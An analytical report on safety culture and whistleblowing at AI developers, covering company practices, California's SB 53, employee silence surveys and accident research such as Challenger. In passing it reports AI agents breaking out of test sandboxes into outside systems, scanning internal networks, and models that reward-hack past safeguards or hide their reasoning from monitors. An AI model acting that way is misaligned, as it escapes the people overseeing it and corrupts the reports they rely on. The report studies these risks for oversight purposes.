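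A Google spokesperson said the company had "always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility", according to NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks*. Google also points to its internal reporting channels and its policy against retaliation. Liguori said people were afraid of retaliation and felt watched. The open discussion of the clause is some evidence for Google's account, because it suggests that at least some employees felt able to criticise their employer in front of colleagues. But two people who had already left took the first risk, before that discussion took place.

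Wiblin argues in a later episode that public criticism works partly because AI companies fear their staff will conclude they are working for "the bad guys". Google seems to have given up a contract clause under this pressure, but it lost little by doing so. The pressure did not reverse the Pentagon deal, which involved much more money and political favour.

Other departures are weaker evidence about Google. Bilal Chughtai and Josh Engels both left its AGI safety team in 2026 because they feared where the whole industry was heading. According to DNA India's *‘AI can kill us all’* (2026), Engels said he had enjoyed his work at Google and had turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI. He stayed in the safety field by joining METR.

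### Meta

Meta put its AI work into a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, in June 2025, under Alexandr Wang. Two months later it divided the work among four groups, responsible for frontier models, research, products and infrastructure, with no separate group for safety. People in each group may have worked on safety, but the plan didn't identify anyone who could hold back a model over its builders' objections. Meta cut about 600 jobs from the division that October and made further changes in 2026. It remains unclear from outside where someone with that authority would sit.

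NPR reported in May 2025 that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of the privacy and social risk assessments for its products. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle new or complex ones. This is a sensible use of experts' time if the sorting is accurate, but a dangerous feature misclassified as low-risk can be released without anyone with relevant knowledge seeing it.

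Human review also failed at Meta. In August 2025 Reuters published parts of an internal document that allowed the company's chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the document. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, removed the passages after Reuters asked about them, and said they were mistaken and inconsistent with its policies.

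This is some of the most useful evidence about Meta's culture because the rule was in writing and several departments had agreed to it. Perhaps each department checked the document only for problems in its own field, as Westrum's bureaucratic organisations do. Or someone may have objected and been overruled. Meta's explanation that the passages were mistakes is consistent with either possibility.

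On 5 August 2026 Meta disclosed that one of its models had got into an outside organisation's systems during a test by Irregular. According to ETV Bharat, the company said the model had not escaped a secure testing environment or carried out an advanced cyberattack. Both statements could be true, but a model that finds an open connection can get into outside systems without doing either. The main safety questions are whether the model should have used the connection and whether anyone at Meta would have noticed. Meta's disclosure was prompt, though, and came more than six weeks before Google's.

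In September Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the company had delayed a model in its Muse family over safety and security concerns. He suggested that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down. The delay gives his view some support, because a company that holds back a model when it finds a problem needs less outside pressure to do so.

But a single delay doesn't resolve the concerns of people who want a collective slowdown. They worry about what a company will do when a delay would let a rival overtake it, and one company's restraint doesn't slow the others. Zuckerberg was also describing Meta's caution while arguing against outside limits on the company. The delay would be better evidence with more detail about what the testers found, who asked for more time and what Meta fixed before going ahead.

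### xAI

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without a model card. Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised the company publicly, which rivals seldom do to each other by name. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, replied that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. xAI published a model card on 20 August, six weeks after the launch. It gave results for misuse, dishonesty and knowledge useful for weapons, and described filters against requests about biological and chemical weapons.

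The card supports Hendrycks to some extent, but it dates from August, so it can't show how much xAI knew in July or whether a bad result would have stopped the launch. Users had to rely on the company's claims during those six weeks.

Grok's public failures are better evidence of how xAI learns. In May 2025 the chatbot began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions and promised to publish them, stop employees from changing them without review, and have staff monitor its answers around the clock. On 8 July, the day before Grok 4 launched, Grok praised Hitler in posts. xAI apologised and explained that outdated instructions had been active for 16 hours.

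The two failures had different immediate causes, and xAI explained both fairly quickly. But both came from a change to the chatbot's instructions, and the monitoring xAI had promised either failed to catch the second failure or took most of a day to have an effect. This looks like Hudson's reactive step.

In January 2026, while regulators were objecting to sexualised images that Grok had made of real people, CNN reported that xAI had a smaller safety team than its rivals and that several members had left in the preceding weeks. Departures do more damage to a small team, because a team of ten that loses three people may lose everyone who knows how a particular safeguard works. A small team needn't be a bad sign on Hudson's ladder if other staff also do safety work, but Grok's repeated failures make it hard to believe that they did at xAI.

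Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reported that two of xAI's co-founders quit within 24 hours of each other in February 2026. The article includes them in a wave of departures over safety, ethics and speed, but doesn't give either man's reason for leaving. Co-founders leave companies for many reasons, so these departures shouldn't count as evidence about safety without a stated reason.

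In its safety framework, xAI says that it may shut a system down temporarily in an emergency. The planned questions for the employee survey that helped its SaferAI score are about what staff expect from AI, such as capability gains and benchmark results. They don't cover safety climate, such as whether an employee has ever kept quiet about a fault. The survey would be much more useful with a question about what happened the last time an employee raised a concern.

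### Chinese developers

Chinese companies have made promises similar to those of their American rivals. Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024. That December, DeepSeek and 16 other Chinese companies signed domestic commitments, which included setting up safety teams and having people attack their models to find faults. Like the American frameworks, these commitments are espoused values.

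The word "safety" also covers different work in China. Since 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public there have had to meet rules on content, including political content. A count of safety staff would be of little use without a breakdown of their work, because a developer may employ many people to control what its chatbot says and few to find out whether it could help someone make a weapon.

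DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 and published a safety evaluation of it that September, in a peer-reviewed paper in *Nature*. In the evaluation, the model was rated moderately safe on its own and safer with a separate system that filtered risky exchanges. This was useful to people who had downloaded the model and were running it without the filter, but they had to wait eight months for it. The paper is evidence about DeepSeek's testing, but there is too little public evidence on Chinese developers to answer the five questions.

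### The evidence on the five questions

| Question | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened to those who raised a concern? | Gebru lost her job in 2020; Turner got no reply in 2026 | It has whistleblowing policies but enforced a ban on criticism; treatment of testers unclear | Unclear |
| Who could stop work? | Leaders held back Argon; unclear whether a safety body could | Leaders delayed a Muse model; unclear who else could | The company may shut a system down; unclear who decides |
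| What was done about known hazards before a failure? | Unclear for the May test | Several departments approved harmful chatbot rules | It promised checks on Grok's instructions, but they failed again within two months |
| What followed the failure? | Google and Irregular changed the testing process | Meta removed the chatbot rules; unclear what changed after the break-in | xAI apologised and removed the faulty instructions |
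| Who was told, and how soon? | Irregular told Google after about two months; the public learned from the press in September | The public heard within about two weeks of Irregular's warning | The public got Grok 4's test results six weeks after launch |

Google's column has the most names. Google also employs far more AI researchers than xAI, and some of them were willing to sign a complaint, so the higher count doesn't make Google the worst of the three.

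### What public silence means

A company may have few leaks because its staff are satisfied, because they are afraid, or because there are not many of them. Suppose each member of a safety team has a one-in-twenty chance of criticising the company publicly in a given year. A team of 100 will produce about five critics a year. A team of ten will produce none in about 60% of years (0.95 to the power of 10), even if its members are just as unhappy. A year without public criticism from xAI's safety staff would therefore be very weak evidence that they are satisfied.

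Fear is harder to measure, but contracts give some indication of it. The lifetime clause made the silence of former DeepMind employees in Britain as hard to interpret as that of people who signed OpenAI's exit agreements. British law protects certain disclosures in the public interest whatever a contract says, but an employee who isn't sure whether her complaint qualifies may stay silent to avoid a court case.

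Google has promised not to enforce the clause, so former employees who kept quiet because of it can now speak with less risk. If hardly any do over the next year, it becomes more likely that the earlier silence reflected satisfaction, though people who hope to work with Google again will still have a reason to be polite.

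## How employees report safety concerns and what stops them

People who take a company's secrets to a journalist have usually tried to get the problem addressed internally first. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* (December 2025) reports that almost all of the many whistleblowers its reporter has worked with had raised the problem informally, generally more than once, and then tried an official channel before they went to the press. In 2021 the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, reported that three-quarters of the people who received its whistleblower awards had first raised the matter at work. The figure appears in *AI Companies*, a campaign page by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that supports whistleblowers in the industry. Neither source covers people who mentioned a danger once and gave up.

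The hypothetical model Heron was two weeks from launch, and the tester wanted three more weeks to test its hacking abilities. The tester could try each of these routes.

### Manager, hotline and board

An employee with a safety concern would normally start with her manager. The manager then knows who raised it and may also be responsible for the launch date. The employee probably won't lose her job over one conversation. She is more likely to get a dull next project or a lukewarm review, and it would be hard to prove that either was a punishment, especially if she raised the concern informally and nobody wrote it down.

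It can be hard to tell whether an employee was fired for raising concerns. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within a few weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said her objections played no part in the decision and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Koch founded AIWI, and the article presents the case as part of a pattern, but the facts it gives are also consistent with OpenAI's version. Her former colleagues may not know which version is true, but they know that she objected and then lost her job, and that may make some of them more cautious.

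If the manager does nothing, the tester can use a hotline. OpenAI has had an anonymous one since March 2024. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) requires every large frontier developer to provide an anonymous internal channel for staff who work on the most serious risks. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

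Anonymity offers little protection in a small team. If three people ran the cyber tests and only one of them had asked for more time, anyone who reads the report can guess who wrote it. The law firm Debevoise advises companies to keep a whistleblower's name within the investigation (*Preparing for AI Whistleblowers*, 2026), but the tester can't check whether the company does. A former insider told AIWI that managers would automatically find out if an employee attended training on internal whistleblowing. Another, in an anonymous survey, expected that using official channels would lead to "subtle, indirect consequences" more than open retaliation.

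Under SB 53, a company must give a tester who reports a safety concern monthly updates on its investigation. It must also share such reports at least quarterly with its officers and directors, except any she has accused. A quarterly schedule is too slow for concerns about an upcoming launch. If directors receive reports every 13 weeks and she files hers on a random day, they have about a 15% chance of seeing it within two weeks.

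She could also write to a director. Anthropic promised this route in its May 2025 safety policy for complaints about the executive in charge of the policy. But the director would probably ask the chief executive about her message, and he could then work out that someone on the cyber tests had bypassed him.

### What companies publish about their channels

AIWI rates OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Mistral on how much they disclose about their whistleblowing systems. All six confirm that they have a policy, but AIWI lists only OpenAI's as public. AIWI's entry for Anthropic may be out of date, because Transformer reported in December 2025 that the company was about to publish its policy.

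OpenAI published its policy for raising concerns in October 2024. Three months earlier, insiders had complained that the company's confidentiality agreements seemed to require staff to ask permission before talking to regulators, which OpenAI denied. The publication Transformer criticised the policy for lacking detail on how OpenAI protects people who report concerns. Reports also go through OpenAI's legal team, which would have to defend the company if a report led to a legal claim.

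Anthropic's safety policy sent reports of breaches to the Responsible Scaling Officer. He is better placed than a lawyer to understand why a shortened capability test matters, but he also helps decide whether a model is safe enough to release, so a tester who reports one might be complaining to him about his own decision. Sending reports to a technical expert outside the company would avoid both the lack of expertise and the conflict of interest.

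None of the six companies publishes results. AIWI wants them to report how many concerns they receive, how they respond, and what share of the people who spoke up later left. Such reporting is not unusual: a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies found that 54% published statistics on whistleblowing cases. A very small developer might reasonably hesitate, because a line reading "one report, one departure" could identify somebody, but OpenAI and Google are far too large to have that problem.

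Koch told Transformer that one AI developer sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over the campaign. He would not name the company because he was still trying to work with it.

### Dangers that break no law

A tester whose company ignores her can go to a regulator, but whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report illegal acts. This works for fraud, which is illegal even before anyone notices a loss. But in most places in 2024, a developer could legally launch a powerful model after too little testing, and an employee who reported it would have been disclosing confidential information about a bad but legal decision.

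SB 53 partly closes this gap. Its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), protects reports of a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. It also protects employees who report that a large developer has broken its own safety framework, but they have less protection when the framework is vague. Heron's tester can report a breach of the law if the company promised in its framework to draw out a model's full abilities and didn't, but she probably can't if it wrote only that it "may" do so.

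The definition of catastrophic risk is narrow. It covers only a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control.

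The OpenAI staff who found agents scanning the research network in June 2026 could have reported it under the law's rule on danger only if they had reasonable cause to believe the scanning might lead to harm on that scale. Alex Turner's objection to Google's Pentagon contract would probably not qualify, because the law excludes risks from lawful activity by the federal government. Iskander Haykel, an analyst at the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Transformer that dangers such as AI persuasion are hard to fit into laws about public health.

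The special protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The tester qualifies, but an engineer who notices Heron working around a restriction while using it for ordinary programming may not. If she doesn't, she would have to rely on California's older law, which protects reports of illegal acts. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, amendments to the bill removed contractors from its whistleblower protections. People at outside testing companies such as Irregular, which told several developers about the break-ins during their tests, therefore probably get no special protection.

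An employee who qualifies may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, her own managers, or a colleague in a similar role with the power to investigate. If the company then punishes her, she has to show that her report was more likely than not a contributing factor. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing" evidence, that it would have done the same without the report. These rules improve an employee's position in a dispute like the one over OpenAI's fired executive, where each side gives a different reason for the dismissal. But the executive's concerns about child safety would probably not have met the definition of catastrophic risk.

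If an employee puts her name on a report to the attorney general, the office will know who she is. The public can't obtain the report through a records request, though the office may pass it to other parts of the state or federal government. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, credits the law with protecting internal reports and requiring companies to tell staff their rights. From 2027 the attorney general must also publish anonymised information each year about the reports the office receives, which should give outsiders their first official evidence of how employees use this route.

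In the European Union, a 2019 directive protects people who report breaches of EU law, and since August 2026 it has also covered breaches of the AI Act. It extends to contractors and former employees, and it protects some disclosures to the public, for example if the authorities fail to act on a report or the danger is imminent. The directive is broader than California's law in several ways, but it still covers only reports of legal breaches, so it gives little protection to someone worried about a danger that the AI Act doesn't regulate.

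A bill in the US Congress would protect more people and more kinds of report. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), it would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report security weaknesses, breaches of federal law, or a company's failure to respond appropriately to a specific danger to public safety. In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block, but it was still pending in early November. If Congress doesn't pass it before the new members take their seats in January 2027, a member will have to reintroduce it.

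An employee may be able to present a safety problem as a financial one. When a tip leads to penalties of more than $1 million, the SEC can pay the whistleblower between 10% and 30% of the money it collects. Its rules also forbid companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop people contacting it. Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, a tester there could tell the SEC if the company exaggerated its safety testing to shareholders. But the SEC would investigate whether the company misled investors, not whether the model is dangerous. According to Debevoise, the SEC's awards fell steeply to $60 million in the 2025 financial year, and under its current leadership it had brought only one AI-related fraud case by March 2026.

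### Going to the press or resigning

If Heron's tester talks to a journalist, the journalist may be the only person who learns her name. But SB 53 doesn't protect disclosures to the press. If the journalist's newspaper publishes a test report, her employer can check who opened it, and then dismiss her or sue her for breach of confidence.

People who make legal disclosures may also face retaliation even if they try to stay anonymous. Six Meta employees gave a US Senate subcommittee information about child safety for a hearing in September 2025, four of them anonymously. EIN Presswire's *Grassley Probes Meta on Disclosures Alleging Company Disregarded Child Safety Risks* (2026) reproduces a letter in which Senator Grassley asked Meta about an allegation that it had fired two of the four after they cooperated. Both had reportedly received exemplary evaluations. The allegation concerns a social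 media business, but it would give an AI tester reason to worry about helping the same subcommittee.

Employees who resign can no longer be fired, but they are still bound by their contracts. Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in equity when he refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy at Facebook, wrote a critical book about the company, and Meta enforced an arbitration clause that barred her from promoting it. Transformer reported that at a London event in November 2025, she mimed sealing her lips whenever the conversation came close to Facebook.

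A former employee also loses access to new evidence. Heron's tester could describe the shortened test, but if the company replied that it had since finished the work, she couldn't check. The special protections in SB 53 are for employees and don't mention people who have left, whereas the federal bill would explicitly cover former employees.

### What became of the "Right to Warn" letter

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which asked companies to accept four principles. They argued that confidentiality agreements let them raise concerns only with the companies that might be failing to address those concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower law did not help because many of the risks were not yet regulated. Six signatories withheld their names, including all four who still worked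 at OpenAI.

| Demand | Position by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| No agreements that ban criticism about risks, and no loss of vested equity for making it | OpenAI withdrew its terms in 2024; in October 2026 Google promised not to enforce a lifetime ban in some British contracts |
| A verifiably anonymous route to the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation | California requires an anonymous internal route for some staff, but no independent organisation |
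| Freedom to raise concerns with the public, the board, regulators or an independent organisation, while protecting trade secrets | Some critics have spoken openly, but much depends on the employer and the contract |
| No retaliation against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed | SB 53 does not protect disclosures to the press; EU law protects some public disclosures |

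OpenAI replied that it agreed "rigorous debate is crucial". The Decoder noted that Sam Altman was then a member of the company's new Safety and Security Committee. An employee worried about Altman's decisions would have wanted a way to report concerns without going through a committee he sat on.

The fourth demand is the hardest for a company to accept because it would protect people who publish secrets. But the signatories agreed that once an adequate anonymous process exists, employees should use it first and avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily. The demand would therefore have posed less risk to a company that built such a process.

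### How many employees stay silent

Gladstone AI, a consultancy that the US State Department hired to study the dangers of advanced AI, made an early attempt to find out what AI employees say in private. Before publishing its report in March 2024, it spoke to more than 200 people, including staff at leading developers, some of whom worried about the incentives behind their executives' decisions. These conversations are now mainly of historical interest because they predate the Right to Warn letter and SB 53, and they don't establish how common such worries were.

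AIWI interviewed current and former insiders and found that many did not know about or understand their company's internal whistleblowing system. Some suspected that a report would achieve nothing, or even that the system was a trap. The interviewees chose to talk to a campaigning group, so the interviews are better evidence of why employees stay silent than of how many do.

AIWI has also designed a survey with Coventry University for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The survey has to keep respondents anonymous while checking that they work at these companies, so it includes trick questions about industry details to catch impostors. It contains a promise not to collect metadata, but also a notice that metadata on how respondents complete the survey is monitored. This contradiction is unlikely to reassure employees who fear being identified. AIWI says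 it won't compare companies, so the results won't show whether Anthropic's staff feel freer to speak than Meta's.

According to *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026), the marketing company Movchan Agency found that 82% of AI workers had stayed quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking up felt professionally risky, and 54% had done so more than once. When asked why, 42% mentioned fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% mentioned fear of losing equity.

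The headline mentions only "safety", but the question covered concerns about safety, capability or accuracy. The 82% would include someone who didn't object when a speaker overstated a product's accuracy in a sales presentation, or someone who stayed quiet once, years ago, and has spoken up ever since. "AI workers" is also a broad term that could include people who add chatbots to shopping websites. To apply the figure to frontier developers, a reader would need to know how many people answered, where they worked and how the agency found them. A marketing agency also benefits from publishing a number that attracts headlines.

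The 82% therefore can't be used to estimate how many safety staff at OpenAI or Google are silent. The reasons people gave are more believable because they match other evidence. OpenAI's exit agreements threatened employees' equity, and people have good reason to fear a blacklist in a small industry where a few companies do most of the hiring.

The evidence is better on whether companies benefit when employees do report problems. AIWI cites a 2020 study from George Washington University that analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed US companies. Companies with more reports tended to have fewer significant lawsuits and government fines, and to pay smaller amounts. If more reports mostly meant more wrongdoing, those companies should have had more legal trouble.

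The study doesn't show that the reports prevented lawsuits, since good managers might both encourage people to speak up and break fewer laws. It also measured fines and lawsuits at ordinary companies, whereas a dangerous AI model might lead to neither until it had caused serious harm. Still, the study gives executives a reason not to treat many hotline reports as a sign of failure.

### The case for confidentiality

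AI companies have good reasons for keeping many things private. According to Transformer, executives fear that broad whistleblower protection would make their companies unmanageable or let staff pass off leaks of trade secrets as whistleblowing. Publishing safety information can also be dangerous. A tester who published the phrasing that got past Heron's cyber restrictions would help criminals use it.

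Staff also need some privacy to be frank with one another. Researchers who expect newspapers to publish their messages may stop writing down their doubts, which would leave a board or an auditor with less evidence.

These are good arguments for withholding technical details from the public, but much weaker ones for hiding that a test ended early or that an executive overruled a reviewer, since neither fact would help an attacker much. The arguments are weaker still against reports to a regulator, which can examine sensitive material without publishing it.

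A company worried about leaks should therefore want its internal channels to work. Debevoise, which writes for companies rather than whistleblowers, advises answering complaints promptly because frustrated employees are more likely to take their complaints outside the company. It also suggests explaining the costs and competing considerations behind a decision when appropriate. Turner published his account of Google's Pentagon deal after Google's policy staff did not answer his proposal.

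### Letters and anonymous sources

Punishing an employee for signing a letter with a thousand colleagues is much harder than punishing one for writing a letter alone. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", according to Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes sean* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for controlling the pace of AI development. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, said the signatories wanted to be able to pause if necessary.

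The signatories included Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Their support made it safer for junior staff to sign, but it also makes the letter poor evidence of how freely employees can disagree with their leaders. An Anthropic researcher who signed was agreeing with her chief executive. The Right to Warn letter, by contrast, asked employers to give up legal powers they could use against its signatories.

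Employees were more critical when they spoke anonymously. Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful unreleased models. The report drew on more than two dozen sources who knew about the companies' internal debates. Some employees thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted to stop training new models altogether. A middle course under discussion was to keep future frontier models for internal use.

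The two technical worries behind this debate, according to Daily Sabah, are that reward hacking can lead advanced models to get around safeguards, and that some models hide their reasoning or give false explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. If the second worry is right, it weakens the chain-of-thought monitoring that OpenAI extended after the Hugging Face attack, because staff can't rely on the reasoning they read.

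Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve safety. OpenAI pointed to new requirements that could slow its releases. Some employees also feared that executives would put profit before safety. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* notes that Axios didn't name these employees or include a response from executives to that concern.

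Two dozen sources are much better than one, especially if they gave similar accounts independently. But people "familiar with" internal debates may not all be employees, and because the sources chose to talk, their accounts can't show what share of staff at either company holds these views. They may have stayed anonymous because they feared punishment for their opinions, or because they wanted to reveal confidential facts about unreleased models, which many careful employers would forbid.

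Greg Casar, the congressman who had questioned Anthropic about its break-ins, responded that the American people deserved to hear from these employees directly. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that his party, the Democrats, won majorities in both houses of Congress that month. Democratic committee chairs will be able to issue subpoenas from January 2027. A subpoenaed employee would have a reason to speak that her company could not easily call disloyal, but she would normally have to give her name at a public hearing.

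## Whether safety culture changes risk-taking and accidents

Better reporting channels prevent accidents only if the way people treat warnings affects how often things go wrong. Researchers have tested this mostly in factories, mines and hospitals and on oil platforms, by comparing surveys of safety climate with records of behaviour and injuries. How much of this evidence applies to companies that build AI models is a separate question.

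### Safety climate, behaviour and injuries

*Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues, 2009) is a meta-analysis that pools the results of 90 studies. Its results are correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship.

| What the studies compared | Correlation | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| A worker's view of the safety climate and safe behaviour | 0.49 | 31 |
| A group's shared view of the climate and safe behaviour | 0.51 | 10 |
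| A worker's view of the climate and accidents or injuries | −0.14 | 27 |
| A group's shared view of the climate and accidents or injuries | −0.39 | 13 |

To see what −0.39 means, take 200 work groups and divide them into the 100 with the better climate and the 100 with the worse. If climate and accidents were unrelated, about 50 of the better 100 would have fewer accidents than the typical group. With a correlation of −0.39, about 63 would. The other 37 would have a good climate and more accidents than usual. For individual workers, at −0.14, the split is only about 54 to 46. (These figures assume that both measures follow a bell curve, which is only roughly true of accidents.)

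Safety climate predicts behaviour better than it predicts accidents, probably because accidents are rare and depend partly on luck. A worker can leave a ladder unsecured all year and never fall. This is a reason to judge an AI developer more by how its staff respond to warnings than by whether a disaster has happened yet.

Safety climate was also linked somewhat more strongly with voluntary safety work (0.59 for individuals) than with following the rules (0.48), although the margins of error overlapped. Voluntary safety work would include a tester raising a doubt when no procedure requires it.

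### Injuries also change the climate

Only 12 of the 90 studies followed workplaces over time, which makes it hard to tell cause from effect. Suppose a forklift injures a warehouse worker in March and the company surveys its staff in April. The staff will probably rate the safety climate lower than they would have before the accident, even if the earlier climate had nothing to do with it. A researcher who compares the survey with the year's injuries will still find that a poor climate and injuries go together.

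Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010), in *Safety Climate and Injuries*, separated studies by whether they measured climate or injuries first. For groups, climate correlated at −0.24 with later injuries, and injuries correlated at −0.29 with later climate, so causation may well run both ways. The gap between the two figures is small, and results varied so much between studies that in some workplaces there may be no relationship in either direction. An earlier meta-analysis by Clarke had found that climate was the better predictor, but it mixed results for individuals with results for groups.

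One part of climate, whether staff thought managers were committed to safety, did predict injuries better than injuries predicted it (−0.30 against −0.22). Climate predicted injuries less well when researchers counted them over a longer period. A survey from early 2025 would probably be of little use for judging an AI developer that has since doubled in size and reorganised twice.

Some errors in this research make climate look less important than it is. Beus and colleagues cite a US government audit which suggested that workers leave up to two-thirds of injuries unreported, partly because they fear discipline. If underreporting is worst in the worst-run workplaces, they look safer than they are. Other errors exaggerate the link. Many surveys asked how dangerous the job was, which depends more on the work than on the company's attitude to safety, and these questions strengthened the correlation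 with past injuries. *Association between safety climate, safety participation, safety compliance, and occupational injuries*, a survey of building workers in Ethiopia, left out absent workers, some of whom may have stopped work because of an injury.

Even a survey taken before the injuries can't prove that a poor safety climate caused them, since managers who care about safety may also buy better machines. A good climate probably prevents some injuries, but the effect seems moderate.

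These are also mostly everyday injuries to the people who answered the survey. Evidence about disasters comes from investigations, and Griffin and Curcuruto write that reviews of major accidents consistently find that features of management contributed. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because investigators seldom study companies that had the same features but no disaster.

### Westrum's types and software teams

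Software companies are more like AI developers than building sites are, and Google's DORA programme has tested Westrum's typology on them. DORA asks people to rate their agreement with six statements, such as "On my team, information is actively sought", from 1 to 7, and averages the ratings. Teams with higher scores tend to deliver software better and to belong to organisations that perform better.

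IT Revolution's *Westrum's Organizational Model in Tech Orgs* presents this as a natural extension of Westrum's work, since safety is part of a hospital's performance. But a software team can deliver software well and still release something dangerous.

The same problem affects research on psychological safety, the shared belief that people can admit mistakes or challenge a colleague without suffering for it. *Psychological Safety in Software Engineering Teams* (Manzoor, Akbar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 112 studies and found links with productivity, software quality, innovation and satisfaction. It found many suggestions for increasing psychological safety but limited evidence that any of them work or last. A developer therefore has good reason to encourage its testers to speak up, but can't be confident that a particular training course will achieve this.

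### How an organisation drifts into an accident

Correlations reveal little about how a culture leads to an accident. Case studies describe the steps, but the people who write them already know the outcome, which can bias their accounts.

**Production pressure** is the influence of deadlines, revenue and competition on safety decisions. Kroll and colleagues argue that when a project falls behind, managers often make up the time by cutting safety margins. At Chernobyl, the operators had planned a safety test, but the plant postponed it for many hours because nearby factories needed electricity to meet their end-of-quarter quotas. A late shift then ran the test without recognising that the delay had left the reactor in a hazardous condition. Production pressure made the test more dangerous without anyone having to decide that electricity was worth more than safety.

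The statistical evidence for this mechanism is weaker than the evidence from stories. In the meta-analysis by Christian and colleagues, the correlation between workers' sense of being under pressure and accidents was only 0.07. Pressure may matter most when it changes managers' decisions, which a survey of individual workers would largely miss.

**Normalisation of deviance** is Diane Vaughan's term for the gradual acceptance of a known fault because it has not yet caused a disaster. She developed it in a study of the space shuttle Challenger, whose crew of seven died when it broke apart in January 1986. The shuttle's booster rockets were built in sections, and rubber O-rings sealed the joints against hot gas. On some early shuttle flights the gas damaged the rings, which the design did not allow for.

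Engineers examined the damage, explained it and judged that the remaining margin was large enough. The shuttle flew again and returned. When later flights came back with damaged rings, reviewers could compare the damage with what they had already accepted, and the original design mattered less each time. According to Vaughan, most of them were following normal procedures and thought they were being careful.

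On the evening before the space shuttle Challenger's last launch, engineers at the company that made its boosters warned that the O-rings might not seal in the cold. They had seen a worrying pattern but had no proof, and those who favored launching could point to a series of successful flights. Managers at the company and at NASA decided to launch.

The space shuttle's earlier successful flights were much weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. Challenger was lost on the programme's 25th flight. If every launch had carried a 1-in-25 chance of disaster, there would still have been a 38% chance that the first 24 flights would all be safe (0.96^24). An AI developer whose agents have escaped their test environments several times without hurting anyone is in a similar position, and probably has fewer than 24 cases to learn from.

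**Loss of information between departments** made the shuttle's problem worse. Kroll and colleagues note that some people knew about the danger, but they were spread among many teams at NASA and its contractors. A specialist who passes a finding to another department usually shortens it and can easily leave out the doubts. The receiving department may have the one fact that would make the finding alarming, but not know that anyone needs it. The OpenAI leaders who dealt with a compromised server in July 2026 lacked such a fact, which their own responders had found eight days earlier.

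Bad news can also reach the right department and still have no effect. The risk staff at Silicon Valley Bank ran a stress test and found that rising interest rates would hurt the bank's bonds. The bank responded by changing core assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, it sold bonds at a loss, customers rushed to withdraw their money, and the bank collapsed.

In all of these cases, a different culture could have interrupted the sequence. For example, a manager might have refused to run the delayed test or asked why the O-rings were damaged at all. People have long disputed whether culture could interrupt every such sequence.

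### Can a good organisation keep dangerous technology safe?

Supporters of high-reliability theory argue that safety culture can do much to prevent accidents. They studied organisations such as aircraft carriers, which do dangerous work with few serious accidents, and looked for what they had in common. According to Kroll and colleagues, such organisations treat small irregularities as evidence about the state of the whole system, and they value maintenance as well as invention. They spread responsibility for safety widely but make it clear who decides. They also give people overlapping duties so one person can catch another's mistake.

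The sociologist Charles Perrow published the opposing view, normal accident theory, in 1984. He argued that accidents are unavoidable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Complexity lets parts interact in ways nobody foresaw, and tight coupling lets trouble in one part spread to the next before anyone can work out what is happening. He called these accidents normal because they come from the way the system is built, even if they are rare.

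Perrow thought that no way of organising the work could solve this. Staff facing a surprise need the freedom to improvise, but a tightly coupled process requires them to follow central orders exactly, and an organisation can't fully do both. Extra safeguards help with known failures, but each one adds a part that can interact with the others. For example, OpenAI's agents got out of their sandbox through the server that supplied them with software.

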